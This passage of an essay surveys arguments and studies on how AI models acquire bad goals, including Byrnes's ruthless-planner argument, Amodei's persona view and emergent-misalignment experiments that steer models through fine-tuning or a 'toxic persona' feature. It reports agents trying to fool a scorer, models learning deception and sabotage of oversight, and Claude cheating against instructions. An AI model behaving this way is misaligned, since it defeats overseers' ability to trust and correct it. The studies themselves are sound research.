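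Byrnes expects the same thing to happen with more serious rules. An agent punished for lying may learn that it is bad to get caught lying, rather than that it is bad to lie. One that values a person's happiness may look for whatever makes it most probable, which could include drugging the person by force. He is happy for machines to plan ruthlessly when playing chess or designing chips, but the danger grows with how much of the world the planner can affect.

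Byrnes describes the human brain as a planner that learns from reward, yet most people are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which evolved to prevent ruthlessness. In effect, these instincts make the reward model cover other people as well as food. The human case therefore shows that a capable planner can be kind, but not that one would become kind without those instincts or a substitute for them. Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to supply such a substitute.

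Readers of the essay questioned whether search and imitation are the only possibilities. One pointed out that people also learn from many surprising observations, which seems to be neither search nor imitation. Others suggested that a language model might begin by imitating people, then become a planner through reinforcement learning while keeping its roughly human goals.

In reply, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of AI systems in a box for thousands of years and opening it to find whole new sciences. He argues that the systems would have had to decide repeatedly which new ideas to keep, and that without some standard of success their errors would have piled up. As they went on learning, that standard would have shaped more and more of what they did, until little was left of what they had originally learned from people. One commenter replied that training in good character could continue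 throughout. He added that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. He thought it more likely than not that an approach of this kind would produce well-behaved AI.

Which side is right depends on what controls the learning. In the parcel robot, the reward signal overrides the robot's existing values in the long run. A system that chose what to learn from could use its present values to make that choice, and might keep those values much longer, whether they were good or bad. No system has come close to learning alone for centuries, so neither view has been tested directly.

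### Characters learned from text

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that bad goals follow from the nature of training. He thinks arguments for inevitable disaster assume a model with a single, narrow goal that it pursues by calculating consequences. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are "vastly more psychologically complex". They pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or *personas*, from the text they learn to predict. Later training is thought mostly to select among these personas rather than create a new goal.

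Amodei still considers bad outcomes a real risk, though he doesn't think first principles show that they are probable. A model might learn to seek power from fiction, or expect to rebel because it was trained on many stories about machines that do. It might also take moral arguments to extremes and decide that people deserve extinction for the way they treat animals. In that case the moral reasoning itself would have gone wrong, which is a problem for anyone who hopes such reasoning will correct a machine's goals.

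Amodei and Byrnes disagree less about current models than their conclusions suggest. Byrnes accepts that today's language models are not ruthless by default, and almost all of Amodei's evidence concerns those models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face only partly fit either account. They tried to fool a scorer, as Byrnes's planners would, but some gave up their own chances in order to help others.

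The best evidence for personas comes from an unexpected result of *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that in early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways when asked about other things. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Since flawed code alone did not change the models' behaviour, the change seems to have come from what the code suggested about the character of whoever would write it.

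Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that bad advice had the same effect. They created sets of 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted responses that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers led to harmful responses to unrelated questions, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more of these responses than absurd ones.

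A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed just as much, so the fine-tuning did more than remove learned restraint. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. They infer that general badness is easy to specify, because a reward contains far less information than a written example. This may be because the model already represents general badness.

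They looked for that representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then narrowed these down to the ten that had the most control over the bad behaviour. They call the strongest one the "toxic persona". Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Some of the reasoning models wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

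Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models that anyone can download. They made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which fits Amodei's worry about fiction.

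These results count against the strong form of orthogonality, at least for language models. Bad traits come as a group, and keeping one without the others seems to take extra work. If every combination of goals were equally easy to produce, training a model to give bad advice about cars should not change its views on bank robbery. But the results don't favour good goals over bad ones. The same feature can move a model toward good or bad traits, depending on whether one adds or subtracts it, much as the sign of the reward did in 2019.

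The 44 questions test only what a model says, and recommending a bank robbery is different from planning one. To attribute a harmful goal to the model on the functional account, we would need to know whether it chose actions because it predicted that they would do harm. Broad misalignment also appears less reliably outside artificial training data. When Wang and colleagues used wrong answers written by people, they saw it only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

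Learning to cheat on real programming tasks did not make their models broadly malicious either, though it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. Amodei reports a worse result from Anthropic's own training environments. Claude cheated after being told not to, decided that it must be a "bad person" and began to behave badly in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the researchers understand the environments. The prohibition may explain why cheating led to broader bad behavior in Claude, since breaking a rule suggests more about one's character than finding a loophole does.

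Bad character acquired in this way can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 200 harmless examples and completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This is encouraging as long as developers decide what a model learns next, but Byrnes worries about systems that keep learning for a very long time without them.
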